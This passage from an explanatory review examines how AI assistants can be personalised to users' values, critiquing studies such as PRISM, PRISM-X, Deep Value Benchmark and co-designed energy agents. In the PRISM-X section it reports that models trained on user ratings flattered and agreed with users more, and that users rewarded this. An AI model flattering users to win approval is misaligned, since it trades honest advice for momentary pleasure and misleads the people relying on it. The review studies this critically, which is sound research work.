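| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Targeted values | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Targeted values and trained add-ons | 0.52 | 0.59 | Not tested |

Demographics made almost no difference, so developers can't use them instead of asking about values. Targeted instructions worked better than the full profile with all three models, but the shorter list may not be the main reason. When the researchers removed the instruction about lower-priority values, the correlation for Llama fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about what the full profile achieved. The two figures come from different sets of replies, but much of the advantage seems to have come from telling the model which values to give lower priority.

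The system worked worst for people who put self-enhancement first. With targeted instructions, the correlation for Llama was 0.23 for people whose top value was power over others and 0.47 for those who put the protection of nature first. The add-ons raised these figures to 0.41 and 0.61, but didn't close the gap. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that language models tend to give cautious and prosocial advice by default, so values that fit such advice are easier to express. The correlation was also low for people who put personal security first (0.26 with targeted instructions).

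With stronger personalisation, the replies' reasons supported their recommendations less well. A language model rated this support on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.00 with no profile to 3.81 with targeted instructions and 3.41 with targeted instructions and add-ons. Human raters' averages fell less, from 4.10 to 4.04 and 3.88, so the model's scores may be too low.

Human readers also noticed less of the personalisation than the correlations suggest. In a separate check, 51 people rated on a six-point scale how strongly replies emphasised certain values. Targeted instructions raised the average rating for the target values only from 4.44 to 4.62 and barely changed the ratings for other values.

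None of these results show whether users prefer the personalised advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh define alignment as a match between the values in a reply and the user's profile. They chose not to rely on users' own judgments because these also depend on other qualities of the reply. Their measure can also miss relevant values, because the same kind of relevance marking selects the targets and decides which values count in the evaluation. If the classifier overlooks a value, a reply is not penalised for ignoring it.

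### How scoring changes Ana's advice

Suppose Ana's parents offer her a salaried post in the firm her grandmother founded, and she asks whether to take it or go freelance. The classifier gives self-direction, security and tradition a 1. It gives caring 0.5, because her parents could use the help, and achievement 0. These are the products for her direct ratings:

| Value | Relevance | Raw rating | Raw product | Centred rating | Centred product |
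|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Security | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Tradition | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Caring | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| Achievement | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The raw ratings make self-direction and security the targets and mark nothing as a lower priority, because a rating between 0 and 1 is never negative. The centred ratings make self-direction and caring the targets and mark tradition as a lower priority. The instructions then omit security, which is neither a target nor below Ana's average, so the reply might not mention the steady income. Her portrait scores also replace security with caring as a target.

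Centring is useful for flagging tradition, but the choice of targets shouldn't depend on it. It keeps Ana's ratings in the same order but changes the order of the products, because a value with a relevance of 0.5 loses only half as much as a value with a relevance of 1. Security ranks above caring only if the assistant subtracts less than 0.75, and Ana's average is 0.80. If the list had also included power and she had rated it 0.30, her average would be 0.72 and security would be a target again, although power has nothing to do with her question.

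The rule also treats the relevance marks as exact quantities, although a mark of 0.5 means only that the request partly involves a value. With the centred ratings, caring ranks above security only if partial relevance counts for more than a third of full relevance, and there is no particular reason to set it at half.

Multiplying also works poorly for values at or below the user's average. A value at the average gets a product of 0 even if the whole request is about it. Below the average, higher relevance makes the product lower, so an irrelevant value ranks above a relevant one. If Ana asked a question that involved only tradition, the two highest products would belong to values that the question doesn't involve. A developer would have to exclude values with a relevance of 0 to prevent this.

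The rule leaves out the stakes as well, so Security gets a 1 whether Ana could lose £200 or her home. The rule also assumes that a request involves the same values for everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same scenario may bring different values to mind for different people, and suggest personalising relevance too.

The assistant could avoid relying on centring to choose the targets by taking them only from values marked 1, in order of importance, and using the centred scores only to decide what to play down. For Ana, the targets would then be self-direction and security, with tradition as the lower priority. Because her two target values are only 0.05 apart, the assistant should also ask how much income she would give up for her independence.

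A developer who replaces the questionnaire with direct ratings from 0 to 1 also needs new cut-offs for describing full profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh set the cut-offs between their five bands at −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1 on centred PVQ scores. With these cut-offs, Ana strongly prioritises caring, moderately prioritises self-direction and gives tradition a much lower priority. But her centred direct ratings all lie between −0.30 and +0.15, so all five values would fall in the "near average" band.

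### Values and surface preferences in past choices

An assistant could also skip the profile and show the model what Ana has chosen before. But the options she chose between usually differed in several ways. Suppose she has always picked jobs that let her set her own hours, and these all happened to be at small companies. A model could infer that she values independence or that she likes small companies. If it infers the second, it might recommend a small company with fixed hours.

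In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models infer a user's values or surface preferences from the user's choices. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The preferred tool always combined the same value with the same surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language. The rejected tool combined a different value, such as justice, with informal language. The researchers then swapped the surface features and asked whether the user would choose the informal tool that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

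A model would score 1 if it always followed the value, 0 if it always followed the surface feature, and 0.5 if it guessed. The average across nine models and 104,725 answers was 0.30. Individual models ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The models followed tradition more often than any other value (0.51).

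The number of earlier choices made almost no difference. The value and the surface feature always appeared together, so 40 examples did no more than 5 to separate them. For the same reason, predicting the surface feature wasn't strictly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this perfect overlap as a worst case and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the scores. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

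In a related check, people predicted 91% of the choices correctly after researchers told them which value the user put first. Language models were also highly accurate when they received the values in words. The difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from choices, which is a reason to ask Ana about her values and give the model her answer. If the assistant has only her choices, it should look for ones that distinguish between the two explanations. For example, it could ask whether she would prefer flexible hours at a large company or fixed hours at a small one.

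### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

Even with the right values, a model can use them to argue for either option. In the experiment from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, each of the 121 participants read eight dilemmas and saw replies from three AI advisors. The researchers used each person's PVQ scores to work out which option that person's values favoured. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. For someone who puts benevolence above achievement, the advisors replied as follows. The last column shows how often participants chose each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas:

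| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about her | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay at home and prepare | Not overextending yourself sustains the friendship | 40% |

The researchers suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative but starts from what they care about. A simpler explanation is that the study misjudged some participants' favoured decisions, which it inferred from a short questionnaire without asking what they would do. If many participants wanted to stay at home despite caring about their friend, the advisor classed as disagreeing with them in fact agreed. The result also doesn't show that matching reasons are enough on their own, since changing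 only the reasons made no detectable difference when the advisors recommended the favoured decision (31% against 29%).

Both kinds of match matter when judging personalised replies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected ratings of which values a reply expresses. Advice to go to the party and advice to stay at home could both be rated highly for caring, so a developer has to test separately whether a reply makes the right recommendation.

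Participants then chose advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would do. Their preference for the advisor that matched only their reasons disappeared, as choices shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the one that matched both. Participants chose to have no advisor 12% of the time when they could consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering a hostile public comment, so the difference between 12% and 38% isn't due to the tasks.

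People with stronger priorities were also more likely to refuse help with drafting. Those with the largest gaps between competing values refused it 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the smallest gaps. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that users with the clearest profiles may be among the least willing to let an assistant write for them. Even if Ana's profile is clear, her assistant should therefore ask separately what it may do without checking with her.

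### Asking users whether the assistant reflects their values

A developer can also ask users directly how well an assistant fits their values. Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale for this purpose. They collected 1,429 questions from existing questionnaires, reduced them to 106 with the help of seven experts, and had about 600 people answer these after watching or reading about an AI system. After further analysis, they kept 13 statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

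Eight statements measure value understanding, which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. An example is that it "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure value manifestation, which is whether the system's actions reflect those values. All five are worded negatively, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action", so they are reverse-scored. Each part's score is the average of its statements' scores, and the overall score is the average of the two parts.

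The overall score can conceal a large difference between its two parts. If Ana's assistant explains her dilemma well but then sends the wrong email, she might give it 4.5 for understanding and 2.0 for manifestation. The overall score would be 3.25, the same as for an assistant that is mediocre at both. The developer should therefore look at the two scores separately, which in this case would show that the assistant's actions need to improve rather than its explanations.

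Both parts are reliable, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.91. To check that the scale responds to real differences, the researchers showed people a careful or a risky self-driving car, or a travel assistant that planned a budget trip to London either correctly or for London, Ontario, while also ignoring the budget. The table shows the difference between the better and the worse version in standard deviations:

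| | Self-driving car | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Value understanding | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Value manifestation | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Confusing two cities is mostly a mistake about facts, so a low score may reflect incompetence rather than the wrong values. Value manifestation also correlated 0.67 with ratings of the system's reliability and competence. People judged videos and written examples, not assistants they had used themselves. There are no norms yet, so a score of 3.25 is useful only for comparing the system with another system or an earlier version.

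The researchers also derived a six-statement version, short enough for Ana to complete after an important task. They suggest developers could test such ratings as a training signal, but warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to seem understanding without becoming more understanding. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

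### When users help to build the agent

Users' impressions may be especially misleading when they helped design the system. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent their preferences about household energy. Each person completed a survey that included a 21-item values questionnaire, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own answers. If an answer was too far off, the system updated the description and tried again.

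Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents a new set of scenarios, the agents' answers matched well for some people and badly for others. The agents gave strong answers more often than the participants and never chose the neutral option, which participants sometimes did. The agents also resembled each other more than the participants did. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when little renewable power was available, whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. Users who opposed the proposal worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents emphasised benefits to the electricity grid.

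Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and gives several reasons why it might inflate confidence. Participants mostly saw tests that ended well, because the system kept revising the description when an answer was wrong. They saw only their own agent, so they couldn't notice that everyone else's gave similar answers. The descriptions were often flattering, and people tend to accept general statements as personal insights when told they are. Participants may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to make it.

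Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. This could be useful reflection, but it also means that an agent and its user can come to agree because the user's view has changed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh raise the related concern that advice tailored to someone's values is probably more persuasive to that person, whatever the provider's aims.

The evidence for overtrust is tentative. Fell's study had only 12 participants and no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that helping to design an agent raised participants' trust. People's views on unfamiliar energy schemes may also change from one day to the next, which would produce some mismatches even with a perfect agent.

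The similarity between agents suggests a check for Ana's assistant. It could answer the same new questions twice, once with her profile and once with the profile of someone with very different priorities. If both sets match Ana's own answers equally well, the match comes from the model's usual answers and her profile has added nothing.

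## Checking stated priorities against what people choose

Comparing Ana's profile with a stranger's shows whether her profile changes the assistant's answers in ways that suit her. A developer who wants to know how much it helps can test it on held-out choices, which are choices kept aside while building the profile. The test has four steps:

1. Build a profile from a person's ratings, questionnaire answers or past choices.
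2. Keep aside other choices by the same person, ideally from a later day.
3. Predict those choices with a pooled model, which has learned from many people what users generally prefer but knows nothing about this person.
4. Add the profile, predict the same choices again and compare the results.

Without the third step, a profile can look better than it is. Suppose the assistant uses Ana's profile to predict which of two replies she prefers, and is right 70% of the time. A pooled model might be right 69% of the time, because most people dislike confused or unhelpful replies. Her profile would then have added only one percentage point.

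The pooled model also has to predict choices well. If most people prefer longer replies but the model doesn't account for length, adding "Ana likes long replies" will improve its predictions. The improvement looks specific to Ana, although the same sentence would have helped with almost anyone.

### What people rewarded in AI responses

Chen and colleagues ran this test on the PRISM data. The 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, then had about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses. The highest- and lowest-rated responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so people clearly distinguished between them.

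The researchers used software to measure 12 features of each response. Seven stood in for the attributes in the survey. For example, the software counted cautionary phrases as a measure of safety, and numbers and capitalised words as a measure of factuality. The other five, which included length, lists and refusals, had no counterpart in the survey.

Length affected scores most. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

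To see whether people rewarded what they had called important, the researchers let the weight of each feature vary with the person's priorities:

weight of a feature for one person = *β* + *γ* × stated priority

Here *β* is the average weight, and *γ* is the change in weight when someone's priority for the matching attribute is one standard deviation higher. If people reward what they say matters to them, *γ* should be positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. Helpfulness was a partial exception, since people who gave it a higher raw rating also rewarded relevance more (0.50 points).

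The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the attributes differently. After each conversation, participants had rated how well their chosen response performed on each attribute. The researchers used ratings from half the participants to estimate how strong each model seemed on attributes such as safety and creativity, then tested whether the other half favoured models that seemed strong on the attributes they prioritised. They also tried an intermediate measure, which combined all 12 text features in the way that best predicted people's perceptions.

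| How the researchers measured an attribute | *γ*, each measure on its own | *γ*, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| The text feature designed for it | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| A combination of all 12 text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who put creativity first gave higher ratings to models that others found creative. A model that seems creative often seems helpful and factual too, so the researchers checked whether general quality could explain the higher ratings. When they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average coefficient was −0.06. When they removed general quality from the perceptions, a smaller but clear link remained (0.29, standard error 0.08).

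Stated priorities therefore provide some information about what people reward, but even an effect of 0.93 points is small when responses to the same prompt typically differ by 52 points.

### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests were much more closely related to the weight people gave to length. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their conversations would have an estimated weight 6.16 points lower than someone who made no length requests, enough to cancel the average preference for longer responses. Few people asked that often, so this figure illustrates the slope rather than a typical user.

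The link also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations (3.50 points), so participants weren't just explaining ratings they had already given. People's relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about length.

The researchers estimate that the software used to find these requests detected about 22% of those for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones, and that roughly a quarter of the requests it flagged were mistakes. The true relationship could therefore be stronger or weaker than the reported one. Even so, an assistant should ask Ana how long she wants its replies to be instead of inferring it from how much she values helpfulness.

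### How much the profile improved predictions

For the held-out test, Chen and colleagues used the 1,309 people with at least four conversations. The pooled model put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows how this changed when they added information about the person or improved the pooled model itself:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
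|---|---|---|
| Comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which models the person had rated highly | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Stated priorities, matched to perceptions of the models | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
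| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct pair in about 770. Each conversation has four responses, which make six pairs, so the assistant would get one extra pair right about every 130 conversations. The better pooled model would do so about every 15.

Even the 0.13 may be partly luck. The researchers made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and personal information were useless, at least one interval would still lie entirely above zero about a quarter of the time.

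Personal information can also make predictions worse, as demographics did here. A model that learns a false rule about a group of users will apply it to everyone in that group.

Ranking accuracy is the right measure for an assistant that has to choose between two replies, but it isn't the only one. Feature weights learned from a person's own ratings reduced the error in predicting exactly how many points they would give a reply, but didn't help predict which reply they would prefer.

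### Why the profile added so little

People may not know what drives their ratings. Policy-capturing studies, which infer weights from repeated judgments, have often found this. But Chen and colleagues' text features were too crude to show it. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual a response seemed to participants (0.01 on a standardised scale), while longer responses seemed somewhat more factual (0.09). Someone who wants factual answers and rates long ones highly may therefore be following her priorities as she understands them.

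The much stronger result for perceived attributes supports this explanation, but part of the improvement could come from averaging rather than from a closer match with what people meant. Each model's reputation averages many people's judgments, so it contains less random error than a feature of a single response.

Priorities also depended on the conversation. When the topic was controversial, each standard deviation of length raised a response's score by 1.68 points more than it did otherwise, and refusals lowered the score by less. Because these changes were common to most participants, a pooled model can learn them without any information about the person. Changes specific to one person, like Ana's different priorities for her health and her career, are harder to learn from six conversations.

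Personal feature weights most likely failed because there were too few conversations. The researchers found real, lasting differences between people, especially for length. On a common scale, the average weight of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. But when the researchers estimated the weights separately from each half of a person's conversations, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.02.

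Simulations showed that this result is expected with so little data. If people truly differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length would be only 0.044. Assuming the same method and independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula then implies that estimating a person's length weight with a reliability of 0.50 would take roughly 60 conversations, whereas asking the person whether they prefer short answers takes a few seconds.

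Too few conversations can't explain the result for stated priorities and text features, however, because that analysis estimated *γ* from everyone's ratings at once and didn't need an accurate weight for each person. Error in the importance ratings would matter more. If half the variation in stated priorities is noise, the true *γ* would be about 0.18, twice the estimate of 0.09 but still small.

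These results concern only attributes of short responses from late-2023 models. No PRISM participant had to choose between security and independence, so Ana's value profile could predict her life decisions better or worse than these results suggest.

### Personalised models two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation by training models on people's earlier ratings and letting the same people try them. The 530 returning participants talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which:

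- a generic model;
- a model trained on the pooled PRISM ratings of all participants;
- a model trained on the same ratings, with an extra component learned for each person;
- a model that received a description of the person in its instructions.

Each participant wrote an opening prompt, picked the best of four answers, continued all four conversations and then rated each one from 0 to 100. They repeated this for four kinds of topic.

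| Version | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings. The personal component added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant difference. When participants ranked the four conversations rather than rated them, the difference between the two trained models was not detectable.

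Written profiles may still be useful, because the poor result for descriptions may be partly due to answer length. These answers were shorter than the others (262 characters on average, compared with 306 for the generic model), and every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, descriptions no longer reduced a model's chance of being chosen. The content of the description may matter too. Models given a summary of the person's preferences and past conversations were rated 59 on average, compared with 52 for those given only demographics.

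Outdated preferences probably don't explain why the personal component added so little. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be reluctant to disown what they wrote, but fewer than half edited it when given the chance, and most edits were small.

People's judgments are also noisy, so even a perfect profile would fail to predict some of their choices. After each set of conversations, participants rated and ranked the four models, but they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time.

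Kirk and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes. Given the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from predicting which answers people generally like rather than from using the profile.

The simulated users did reproduce the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly. A developer who tested an assistant only on simulated users could therefore identify the most popular model but learn little about whether the assistant identifies Ana's priorities correctly.

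The experiment also casts doubt on using choices as the standard. The trained models flattered and agreed with users more than the others did, and participants rated more flattering conversations higher, even after adjustment for length. A profile that predicts such choices well might describe what pleases Ana at the time rather than what she values. If she says she wants honest criticism but picks the flattering reply, the assistant shouldn't automatically conclude that her stated priority was wrong.

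### Stated tastes in reading

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected far more choices per person. Sixty readers first answered questions about their reading habits and rated the importance of 12 qualities, such as an original style or rich characters. Each then read 100 pairs of short literary texts and chose one from each pair. Readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, so their tastes varied widely.

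The researchers tried many ways of predicting the choices. The table shows some of the results, two of which follow from the differences they report:

| What the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model trained on 90 of the reader's choices | 75.8% |
| Simple statistical model (logistic regression) trained on 90 choices | 62.4% |
| AI-written summary of 90 choices, given to OpenAI's o4-mini | 61.4% |
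| Survey answers and demographics, given to o4-mini | 61.4% |
| Five of the reader's choices, given to o4-mini | 56.5% |

The top figure, which puts observing choices far ahead of asking, is probably much too high. In each run, the researchers tested the model on 10 choices after each of 10 rounds of training and kept the best result. Someone who answered 10 questions at random, did this 10 times and reported only the best score would get 74% on average. The model's attempts were not independent, so the bias is smaller, but it could still account for much of the lead.

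The logistic regression had no such advantage, and it did about as well with 90 choices as o4-mini did with the survey. This makes the survey look more useful than Chung and colleagues suggest when they emphasise how little stated preferences helped. But o4-mini's 61.4% may come more from its general sense of good writing than from the survey. Without any information about the readers, it predicted the majority's choice about as well as a specially trained model, which was correct 67.7% of the time. That figure isn't a baseline for the table, because it measures how well the model predicted what most of three readers preferred, rather than what one of them preferred. A better test of the survey would compare o4-mini's accuracy on each reader's own choices with and without it.

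### Sliders for a social media feed

People can also state their priorities for a particular product. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built 19 sliders that people used to set their value priorities for Twitter/X feeds, each running from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplied these scores by the slider settings and ranked posts by the total. If a user sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post about security needs a score four times as high as a post about tradition to rank equally.

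Participants had completed the 57-item PVQ just before using the sliders. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the correlation between a person's slider settings and PVQ scores averaged 0.39 and was positive for 94% of them.

Some of that agreement may not be specific to the individual. Most people rate caring high and power low, so Ana's slider settings would probably also correlate with Ben's PVQ scores. Answering the PVQ first may also have reminded participants of values that they then set higher on the sliders.

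The correlation could also be far below 1 even if both measures are accurate. The PVQ measures what matters to Ana in life, while a slider records how she wants to change what she reads. Pleasure and novelty were already the most strongly expressed values in participants' ordinary feeds, so a person who values both highly has good reason to leave those sliders alone. A person can also value safety in life without wanting to read about burglars.

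A developer should therefore test each measure on the decisions it is meant for. Ana's slider settings should predict which feed she prefers, and her PVQ scores should predict which job or treatment she chooses. The developer could reasonably use her PVQ scores to choose the initial slider settings, as long as she can change those settings.

The researchers tested whether people could tell the value-ranked feed from the usual one, not which they preferred. In the first experiment, 141 people saw feeds ranked by one of their top PVQ values and picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several.

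Guessing would give 50%, so these figures overstate how often people recognised the feed. If people either recognise the feed or guess, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment, 45% with one slider and 23% with several. Recognition in the first experiment also varied by value, from 90% for caring to 69% for personal security and 62% for self-direction in action. Ana would therefore find it harder to see whether the system had understood her wish for independence than her concern for others.

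### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have built AI profiles of the same people from both direct ratings and forced choices, then compared how well each predicts held-out choices. The three closest studies had different designs. Maio and colleagues had the same people rank and rate values, but long before AI assistants existed. Lee and colleagues gave the two formats to different people and looked at reported behaviour. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built all their profiles from a single questionnaire.

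Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment in which people state both abstract priorities and concrete preferences about the same qualities before judging any responses. A similar design could compare ratings with forced choices. Each participant would rate ten values from 0 to 1 on one day and complete 12 best-worst sets on another, with the order of the two tasks randomised. Later, they would make 40 choices between equally sensible pieces of advice that favour different values. A pooled model would predict these choices by itself, with the ratings added, with the best-worst scores added, and with both added.

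Such a study needn't be large if the difference between formats is big enough to matter. Suppose the two profiles lead to different predictions for a fifth of the choices. If the choices are independent and the better format has a similar advantage for everyone, about 100 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 1,600 participants.

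Testing Ana alone gives too little evidence to tell whether her profile improves predictions. Suppose her assistant holds out 20 of her choices, and the pooled model predicts 13 correctly while her profile predicts 15. If the two disagreed on only four choices, her profile was right on three of them. A profile no better than chance on those four would do at least that well 31% of the time. A developer has to combine results from many users to find out which format works better, and can use Ana's own held-out choices mainly to spot a profile that is badly wrong.
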